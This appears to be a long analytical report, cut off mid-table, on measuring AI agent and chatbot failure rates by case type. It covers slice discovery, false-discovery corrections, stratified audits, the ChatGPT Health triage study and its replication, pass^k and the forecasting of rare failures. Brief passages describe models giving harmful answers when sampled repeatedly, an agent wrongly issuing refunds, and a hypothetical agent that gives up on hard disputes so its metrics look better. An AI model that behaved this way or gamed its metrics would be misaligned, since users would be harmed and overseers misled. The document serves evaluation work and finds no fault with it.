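Clustering by similarity doesn't account for whether the agent succeeded, so the company still has to calculate each cluster's failure rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, which worked well on the chest X-rays. Only 17% of the collapsed lungs in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The method separated almost nothing on the bone and joint images.

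**Slice discovery** looks for slices, which are groups of similar cases that are prone to errors. One well-documented method, Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), was designed mainly for images and works in three steps.

1. Domino gives every image an embedding, using a model trained on images paired with text. A picture of a bird and the word "bird" end up close together.
2. It divides the images into slices. For image *i*, let *z* be the embedding, *y* the correct answer and *ŷ* the classifier's answer. Domino looks for the slices *j* that make this sum as large as possible:

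   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of images in slice *j*. The next term is large when an image lies close to the centre of the slice. The last two are large when images in the slice have the same correct answer and the classifier gave them the same answer, as with collapsed lungs that it called healthy. A higher γ puts more weight on shared errors and less on similarity. Domino alternates between assigning images to slices and updating each slice until the sum stops improving.
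3. It averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and describes the slice with the closest match among thousands of phrases.

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 tests on photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each containing a known group of cases on which a model did badly. Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When the group was a rare kind of photograph, Domino's first-choice description was the right name or a synonym 35% of the time.

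So Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, although every test contained one. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves worry that such tools could give people "a false sense of security". Newer embeddings may do better, and the miss rate could be quite different for customer conversations. But a company that finds nothing with a method like this learns very little about whether its agent has a failing case type.

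The choice of embedding makes a large difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that a model learns during training to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task. Its embeddings may therefore lack the information that distinguishes the failing cases. This fits Domino's results on photographs, where embeddings from the failing classifier did almost 15 points worse than embeddings from general-purpose models. A company would probably do well to use a separate model for the embeddings and to add account details that the customer never mentions.

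Slice discovery on an agent also requires a verdict on each conversation, and reliable verdicts cost money. People then have to check which failures belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced this checking by letting software choose which errors a person should look at. In tests on detecting toxic comments, they got competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the labels marking which errors belonged to a group.

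Someone also has to check that a group's description is true. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) notes that most earlier evaluations by people didn't test whether the descriptions picked out cases where the model did badly. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which groups the failures of AI agents, has a language model compare each description with every failure in the group and with the most similar failures outside it. This makes the descriptions more precise, but it can't produce a failure rate because the comparison leaves out successful cases.

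### Defining case types by what is known before the agent acts

However a company finds a case type, it should define the type by what is known before the agent acts. Otherwise the agent's behaviour affects which cases are in the group, as it did with the escalation groups at Alibaba.

Suppose a company defines a "complex dispute" as one that takes more than ten messages. Its agent handles 1,000 disputes a month, all of them over ten messages, and fails in 200, so the reported failure rate for complex disputes is 20%. After an update, the agent solves 600 of the disputes in fewer than ten messages and fails in 150 of the remaining 400. The reported rate rises to 37.5%, which would lead a manager who trusted it to cancel the update, even though 50 fewer customers had a bad outcome.

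The definition can also make an agent look better than it is. If the agent gives up on difficult disputes after three messages, those disputes no longer count as "complex", and that group's failure rate falls.

Groups based on the agent's behaviour can still suggest case types. For example, a cluster of conversations in which the agent requested the same refund twice might mostly involve orders paid partly by gift card. The company can then define the case type as "refund of an order paid partly by gift card", identify these cases from the order records, and measure the failure rate over all of them, including those where nothing went wrong.

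First messages are often vague. A customer whose card has been stolen may write only "I don't recognise this bill". The company can make "unrecognised charge" a separate case type and count a missed theft as a failure within it. It shouldn't move the case into the stolen-card group after the agent discovers the theft, because thefts the agent never asked about would then be missing from that group.

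### False discoveries among many case types

Testing many case types separately makes false alarms likely. Suppose a company compares its agent with staff on 100 case types, and the two are equally good at all of them. At the usual 5% significance level, about five case types will still show a "significant" difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

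The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 case types, a result would need a p-value below 0.0005, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This makes false alarms unlikely but also hides many real problems.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. The company sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*th a limit of *k* × 0.05 / *m*. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit, then reports that result and every one before it. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.009 and 0.013. Their limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. If no later value is below its limit, the company reports the first three results, whereas Bonferroni's correction would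 allow only two. Over many such exercises, no more than about 5% of the reported differences should be false on average, if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Another protection is to search in one set of cases and check the results in another. If five of the 100 equal case types pass the first test by luck, each has a 2.5% chance of passing again in the same direction, so at least one false finding would survive in about one of every eight such searches.

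The second set also gives a more accurate estimate of how much error rates differ between case types. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. Questions with a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the others in the half of the data used for searching, and 48 points higher in the half held back. The pattern was real, but picking the most striking results tends to exaggerate their size.

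Repantis and colleagues also tested how often their JANUS procedure raises false alarms. JANUS shuffles the group labels to see how large a difference chance can produce, then uses held-back data to recheck the groups that pass. With 41 candidate groups and no real pattern, it reported at least one group in 8.5% of simulations. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method, with its limit set at 10% and the same second check, did so in 1.4%, so a company has little reason to prefer a new method.

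Checks of this kind also miss real problems. With 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for it to be confirmed in 80% of them. Finding no confirmed differences in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that an agent handles all case types equally well.

The third remedy is to register the important comparisons before looking at any outcomes. The company writes down the case types, what counts as a failure and how it will make the comparison. With ten registered case types instead of 100, it should expect an average of 0.5 false alarms rather than five. It can still search the rest of the data, but should label what it finds as provisional until new cases confirm it.

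These corrections should not determine which rows appear in the report. If stolen-card cases are on the list because of the stakes, the agent's failure rate on them belongs in the report every month, whether or not it differs significantly from the staff's.

### Combinations of features

Problems often arise from a combination of features. An agent may handle urgent cases well in English and ordinary cases well in Polish, but fail at urgent cases in Polish. Splitting the data by such combinations quickly leaves too few cases in each group. With 12 issues, 6 languages, 3 levels of urgency and 4 kinds of account, a company has 864 possible groups. If its 9,000 monthly cases were spread evenly, each group would have about ten. In practice, most would have none or one. Of the 90 urgent cases, four or five might be in Polish, and perhaps two of those would be from new customers.

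Combining features also multiplies the number of comparisons, many of which repeat the same finding. Five of the six patterns that Repantis and colleagues confirmed in their lookup test involved the long chain of lookups, alone or with another feature. They treat these five as one underlying pattern.

Analysts usually set a minimum group size. Repantis and colleagues dropped one feature of a public test because 141 of the 150 questions had it, leaving only nine without it for comparison. A minimum is sensible when searching for groups to report, but it removes the rarest groups first, and some of those may be the most dangerous. A company can begin with single features and examine a combination only if the agent already does badly on one of them, or if someone has a specific reason to expect trouble. If a high-stakes combination has too few cases, the company should report the count and list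 the rate as unknown.

### Groups of people and what the rules ask for

Regulators who ask for separate results mostly want them for groups of people, such as women or older patients, rather than for types of case. The two overlap, since language may affect both, but results for one can't replace results for the other.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Their technical documentation must state accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people the system is meant for, and their instructions for use must include performance for such groups "when appropriate". An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary customer service agent is generally not high-risk, but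 one that assesses people's creditworthiness is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI medical devices in January 2025. The evidence it describes includes subgroup analysis to check for bias, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The head of the FDA's device centre later said it planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA agenda puts that version on its "B-list" of guidance that the centre will publish if resources allow. FDA guidance is a recommendation rather than law, but companies that want approval have good reason to follow it.

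*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for reporting results separately by medical characteristics and scanning equipment as well as by patient demographics.

A study of mammograms shows why both are necessary. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification of regions of interest on mammography* found that models were more likely to miss an abnormality if it was an architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjusting for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. A developer who reported missed cases only by race would have found no significant gap and overlooked the models' difficulty with distortions.

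An agent may handle refunds well on average but badly for customers who write Hindi in Latin script. If older customers have more failures overall, the agent may be serving them worse, or they may have more stolen cards, a case type where the agent fails more often. Comparing older and younger customers within the same case type would help distinguish these explanations, although the groups will often be small.

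## Estimating how an agent performs on a rare case type

After a company chooses its case types, it still has to measure how often the agent fails on each one, usually by having people audit a sample of conversations.

In the earlier example, 1% of cases are urgent. A random audit of 200 cases would include two urgent cases on average, and 13% of such audits would include none. To get about 100 urgent cases, the company would have to audit 10,000 cases. At six minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, 990 of them spent on other case types. If software can recognise urgent cases from the first message, reviewers can audit 100 of them in ten hours.

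The number of cases the company needs depends on what it wants to show. If the agent fails 10 of 20 urgent cases, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 27% to 73%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the agent does worse than staff, who fail 10% of urgent cases. Showing that an agent rarely fails takes far more cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers find no failures in 100 urgent cases. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 cases without a failure 37% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time would do so 13% of the time. At a failure rate of 3%, the chance drops to just under 5%. The 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which *n* cases without a failure would have exactly a 5% chance:

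(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles n independent cases of a rare type without failing, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that type is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 cases the rule gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. A single failure among the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

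The company needs about 300 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At 90 urgent cases a month, collecting 3,000 would take nearly three years. The company can't measure much lower rates by counting failures, so it has to forecast them.

The rule assumes reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the limit for 100 cases rises from 3% to about 3.7%. The rule also assumes the cases are independent, which matters a great deal in the medical studies below.

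### Sampling by case type

In stratified sampling, the company draws a separate random sample from each case type. It can then audit many urgent cases and still estimate the overall failure rate, as long as it weights each case type by its true share *w*. The estimate, *F̂*, is the same weighted average as before, but it uses the failure rates that reviewers found instead of the true ones.

If reviewers audited *m* cases of a type whose true failure rate is *f*, that type adds w²f(1 − f)/m to the variance of the estimate. The variance of the whole estimate is the sum over all case types:

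Var(F̂) = Σ w²f(1 − f) / m

If the company split 1,000 audits evenly among the three case types and counted failures without weighting them, it would report a failure rate of about 23%, when the true rate is 6.35%.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to check a language model that graded chatbots' advice. Two people coded 240 answers, four for each combination of chatbot and urgency level. The researchers weighted each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that answers from common groups counted for more. The two coders agreed with the model 81.6% of the time and with each other 82.6%.

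The company also has to decide how many cases of each type to audit. Auditing one more case of a type reduces the variance by about w²f(1 − f)/m². If this reduction is larger for one type than another, the company can improve the estimate by moving an audit to that type. The best split therefore makes the reduction equal for all types, so *m* is proportional to w√(f(1 − f)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

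Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but it assigns very few audits to urgent cases because their share is small. If the company wants to estimate total harm, it can multiply each type's failures by a severity weight *c*, and the best *m* is then proportional to c × w√(f(1 − f)). The table shows three ways to split 1,000 audits. The last row uses illustrative weights of 1, 5 and 50 for routine, complicated and urgent failures.

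| Allocation | Routine | Complicated | Urgent | Margin of error, overall rate | Margin of error, urgent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | 900 | 90 | 10 | ±1.5 points | ±31 points |
| Neyman | 841 | 138 | 21 | ±1.4 points | ±21 points |
| Neyman with severity weights | 323 | 265 | 412 | ±2.2 points | ±5 points |

Neyman allocation gives a barely more precise estimate of the overall rate than a proportional sample does, and it leaves the urgent rate almost unknown. Compared with plain Neyman allocation, adding the severity weights makes the estimate of the overall rate somewhat less precise and the estimate of the urgent rate more than four times as precise.

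A company with 90 urgent cases a month would need more than four months to collect 412, so it should probably audit every urgent case. It has to guess the failure rates before it can calculate the split. A small pilot audit can inform the guess, and for a type the company knows nothing about, 50% is the cautious choice because it maximizes f(1 − f).

Mislabelled cases can distort the estimate. Out of 100,000 cases, 90,000 would be labelled routine. Under the last allocation, each audited routine case would represent about 279 cases, while each audited urgent case would represent about two. If reviewers find one stolen card that the software labelled as routine, it counts as about 279 mislabelled thefts in the weighted estimate. The true number could be much lower or higher, and the company would have to audit more routine cases to find out.

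### Partial pooling

A company with 40 case types and ten audits of each gets 40 very noisy failure rates. One type may show no failures and another three, even though the agent is equally good at both. Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each rate towards the average, and it moves a rate further when there are fewer cases behind it. A simple version adds *b* imaginary cases, failing at the average rate *r*, to the *m* real cases, of which *x* failed:

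pooled rate = (x + b × r) / (m + b)

The company estimates *b* from its data. If the rates differ between case types by far more than chance would explain, *b* is small and each type's estimate stays close to its own rate. If the rates are similar, *b* is large.

Suppose the average failure rate is 8% and *b* is 20. A case type with one failure in two audits has a raw rate of 50% and a pooled rate of 12%. A pooled rate close to the average is sensible here because two audits provide little evidence. With 50 failures in 100 audits, the raw rate is still 50%, but the pooled rate is 43%.

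Pooling can mislead between these extremes. Suppose the agent really does fail on half of stolen-card cases. Five failures in ten audits would still give a pooled rate of only 22%. Setting *b* to 20 assumes that the true rates typically lie within about 6 percentage points of 8%. A rate of 50% is almost impossible under that assumption, so the formula treats most of the bad result as chance. Pooling brings the estimates closer to the true rates on average across all 40 case types, but it can move the estimate for the most unusual type further away.

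A company can pool stolen-card cases only with other high-stakes case types, or use a model that allows for an occasional outlier. It should also report the raw counts. If the raw and pooled rates for a serious case type differ widely, the best response is to audit more of those cases.

### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care.

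They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results. Three doctors decided how urgent each of the 60 cases was on a four-level scale. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Each case had 16 variants, which combined the patient's race and sex with an optional remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and an optional obstacle, such as a problem with insurance. This produced 960 responses. The prompt required the chatbot to pick one of four letters, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask questions.

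The table shows the 30 cases with a single correct level. A dash marks an error that the scale makes impossible.

| Correct advice | Written cases | Responses | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% | – |
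| All | 30 | 480 | 9.0% | 24.8% |

ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 9.0% of these responses overall but in 52% of the emergencies. The average would hide these failures even more in actual use, where emergencies are probably much rarer than in the test. If 1% of questions were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, ChatGPT Health would rate the urgency too low for 2.9% of questions. An otherwise identical agent that caught every emergency would do so for 2.4%.

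In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee suggested that people in a real emergency would be more likely to call emergency services than to consult the chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some would consult it anyway, and that even rare failures can do harm at large scale.

### How much 64 responses are worth

The 52% figure is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four written cases about two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency of the asthma attack too low in 15 of 16 responses without test results and 13 of 16 with them. For ketoacidosis, it did so in 5 of 16 responses with test results and in none of the 16 without them.

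Sixteen variants of one case are much alike, so they carry less information than 16 different emergencies. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For *n* responses in groups of *k*, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here *ρ* measures how much more alike responses within a group are than responses from different groups. If all 16 variants of a case always got the same answer, *ρ* would be 1 and the 64 responses would be equivalent to 64/16 = 4 independent responses. If the variants were no more alike than separate cases, *ρ* would be 0 and all 64 responses would count as independent.

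The counts of 15, 13, 5 and 0 give a *ρ* of about 0.6, so the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent ones. The 95% interval around 52% would run from 39% to 64% with 64 independent responses, but from about 12% to about 90% with six. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because *ρ* is hard to estimate from four cases and the two asthma cases describe the same illness.

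Another part of the study shows how similar the results can be across variants of the same case. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner for patients with suicidal thoughts, using 14 written cases with 16 variants each. In 12 of the 14, the banner appeared either every time or never. One patient who had thought about taking pills got the banner in all 16 variants, but in none once the researchers added normal test results. This is strong evidence of a problem with that patient's case. But for estimating how often the banner appears for suicidal patients in general, the 224 responses provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones.

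Dividing small groups further makes the estimates even less reliable. For ketoacidosis with test results, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Across all the clear cases that needed care immediately or within 48 hours, it rated the urgency too low for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. These data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so they can't show that the chatbot treats both groups equally.

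Another referee was concerned about the small number of emergencies, and argued that if the variations hardly change the answers, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the small emergency sample limited the precision of their rate, but said the failures were unambiguous. They also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right.

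If those responses counted as well, the share of emergencies rated too low would be 33 of 192, or 17%. That figure averages rates of 88% for asthma, 16% for ketoacidosis and zero for the textbook conditions, so it depends on which conditions the researchers chose to write about. The zero is also uncertain. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.3% for 128 independent responses, but these responses came from only eight written cases. Eight independent cases without a failure would allow a rate of up to 31%.

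### The replication with other answer formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much the result depended on the prompt. They ran only the basic variant of each of the 60 written cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

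They first used the original prompt. They then rewrote the cases the way a patient might put them, without changing the facts, and let the models answer freely. Two language models converted these answers to the four-level scale. Finally, they used the patient's wording again but asked for a single letter. Each model answered each case twice in each format. The table shows how often the models rated the urgency too low, with a range where the two graders disagreed.

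| Emergency case | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, original prompt | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
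| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Correct across all 60 cases | 80.0% (basic variants) | 81.8% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

The last two rows show dilution again. Changing the format moved overall accuracy by less than 6 points but the emergency rate by as much as 33 points. In a fourth format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of emergencies rated too low rose from 17% to 35%.

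Much of the 50% comes from how the graders converted free-form answers to the scale. Every score that was too low for these answers was "within 24–48 hours". Most of the answers told the patient to get seen the same day, and many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if blood sugar was high. But the scale has no level for "today", and the graders had instructions to score only the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. A patient who followed such advice might be quite safe, but one who couldn't check the condition or ignored it might still be at risk.

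Letting a model answer freely can also make it look better. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but always recommended it when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 letter answers and in all 25 free answers. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

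The replication can't separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because each format produced new answers. It also has the original study's weakness, in that all eight failures counted in the 17% came from a single case, asthma with symptoms only.

The correct answer for asthma is disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the emergency department based on clinical guidelines, and they thought the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. The doctor who checked answers for the replication did not think that was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If "within 24–48 hours" were also acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's error rate on emergencies would fall to 5 of 32, or 16%.

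Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic variants alone, where it rated one of four emergencies too low. But this 25% rate is partly due to luck, because in the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health rated only the basic variant as an emergency out of 16 variants.

### Replies and a second test of the original prompt

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replication, but they answered similar criticism during peer review. They argued that the fixed letters let them score every response consistently, and acknowledged that open-ended answers might contain more hedging. They also argued that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better in practice, because real users describe their symptoms less completely.

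OpenAI objected on other grounds. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a single message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make the same criticism of both studies, including their own, and call for tests with scripted replies to the model's questions. Such a test could show whether the model tells a patient who reports high blood sugar in the second message to go to hospital.

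Two of the original authors, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, later helped to run all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a product for doctors. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rated 12.5% of emergencies too low, and that all of these errors occurred in cases without test results. This result and the 17% for the six models suggest that the original prompt does not by itself produce a rate near 52%. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain some of the difference. But all of these figures are based on the same four cases.

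The estimate that ChatGPT Health misses 52% of emergencies is based on two conditions and one answer format. Its overall accuracy of 80% is close to that of the six other models, but this average hides the asthma results, in which the study's doctors considered 28 of 32 responses dangerous. These results are good reason to test asthma and similar worsening conditions much more thoroughly, but we can't use them to estimate how often the product fails in emergencies generally.

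### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues' study of 15 chatbots covers a much broader set of emergencies. It used 112 written psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four urgency levels, with problems ranging from eating disorders to psychosis. For each case, the chatbot got one long message containing everything it needed to judge the urgency.

The chatbots rated the emergency too low in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. If all 415 responses were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.7% to 8.2%. Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for every chatbot seeing the same cases and got an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. That width implies that the 415 responses gave as much information as about 65 independent ones, which is still roughly ten times as many as in the ChatGPT Health study.

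There is much less evidence about any one chatbot. GPT-5.4 caught all 28 emergencies, and Weilnhammer and colleagues give an upper limit of 12.3% for its failure rate. The rule of three gives 10.7%. Their limit is higher because they used a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance on each side and makes the rule roughly 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy, at 42.0%, but missed none of the 28 emergencies, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.5% and missed two. That difference could easily be due to chance, but across the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too cautious.

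The answer format seems to have mattered less here. When the chatbots could give one sentence of free-form advice, they missed about 4% of emergencies instead of 5.5%. However, the grader in this study had to score the most urgent action in an answer, whereas the graders in the replication had to ignore conditional advice. Advice to be seen today and go to hospital if things get worse could therefore pass in this study but fail in the replication.

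The two emergency rates, 5.5% and 52%, are not directly comparable. The illnesses differ, the psychiatric messages were more than 500 words long, and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models rather than a consumer health product. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health product that the study did not include.

A gap between ordinary and dangerous cases also appears in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 7 of all 150 responses (4.7%), but in 4 of the 50 high-risk ones (8.0%). Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% of all responses and 22% of high-risk ones. With only 50 high-risk responses, the confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's 8.0% rate runs from about 2% to 19%, even if the responses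 are treated as independent.

### More cases or more variants

A tester who can collect only 64 responses to emergency cases has to choose between more cases and more variants of each. If *ρ* is 0.6, four cases with 16 variants each give about as much information as six independent responses. Sixteen cases with four variants each are equivalent to about 23 independent responses, and 64 cases with one variant each are equivalent to 64.

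Variants are better for finding out what changes an answer, because each case serves as its own comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose. They found that in cases where the doctors accepted two levels, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of responses with a shifted rating from 3.3% to 13.3%. Their design is much better for measuring the effect of reassurance than for estimating how often the chatbot misses emergencies.

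A company faces the same choice when it audits real conversations. If 100 stolen-card cases all come from one wave of fraudulent text messages, the customers will describe nearly the same events, and the agent will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. The company would learn much more about how the agent handles theft by drawing the 100 cases from a whole year.

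## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations may not appear even in a year's worth of audited cases. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of containing one. A company should expect about 23 such failures in 2.3 million conversations, the number Klarna reported for its agent's first month.

A test with no failures is weak evidence that rare failures don't exist. By the rule of three, 1,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 6,900 failures in 2.3 million conversations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million runs.

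A company can learn more from a small test if it runs each case many times and measures how close the agent came to failing on the cases it passed.

### Running each case many times

Suppose two agents each pass 90% of the tasks in a test. One has a 90% chance of success on every task. The other always passes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. A single run of the test can't distinguish them, but running each task eight times can. The first agent would pass all eight runs on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), and the second on 90%.

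If the inconsistent agent fails a customer, she can try again and will probably succeed. With the consistent agent, trying again is useless, but the company can identify the failing tasks and send them to staff.

*τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated retail and airline customers, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent passes all *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

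C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. If an agent passes four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only passes, so its pass^2 is 60%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It rises with *k*, while pass^k falls. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a substantial gap between the two for every model it covers.

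Newer tests also use pass^k. Sierra, which sells customer service agents and created τ-bench, published *τ-knowledge*. It describes a simulated bank where the agent has to search 698 documents for the right product details and procedures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) presents Thinkingbox-bench, which has 507 tasks in areas such as retail and car insurance. The test checks whether the agent left the company's records in the correct state.

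| Test | Agent | Passed on one run | Passed on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 runs) |
| τ-knowledge, banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) |
| τ-knowledge, banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) |
| Thinkingbox-bench | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Thinkingbox-bench | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |

The GPT-4o scores come from *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If GPT-4o had been equally likely to pass every retail task, it would have passed all eight runs only 2% of the time. It actually did so 25% of the time, so it passed some tasks almost every time and others much less often. On Thinkingbox-bench, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single run and by 30 points on passing all twenty runs, because Kimi-K3 succeeded on many tasks only some of the time.

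Faulty tasks like those Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench Airline also lower pass^k. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* has since corrected many tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets.

The pass^k metric is also an average, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, so it can hide a type of case that the agent fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, reports pass^k separately for each tier of tasks. The agent GLM-5.3-Flash passed 31% of the 48 tasks in one tier on all three attempts. In another tier, it failed all 18 tasks on every attempt.

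Repeated runs reveal nothing about cases outside the test. Twenty runs of 507 tasks are still only 507 tasks, and customers will bring others.

### From repeated runs to a forecast

An agent can pass a case and still have a small chance of failing it next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 requests that they should refuse. When Llama 3.1 8B always gave its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

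*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the small chance that a query produces a given behaviour to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If an agent wrongly sends a refund in 3 of 1,000 runs of the same request, the estimated elicitation probability for that request is 0.3%.

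The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries, which are those with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries can roughly estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a company that expects 100,000 queries needs to know Q(100,000).

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

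ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls along a nearly straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

They then convert the score back into a probability. The numbers in the table are invented, and each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

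| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
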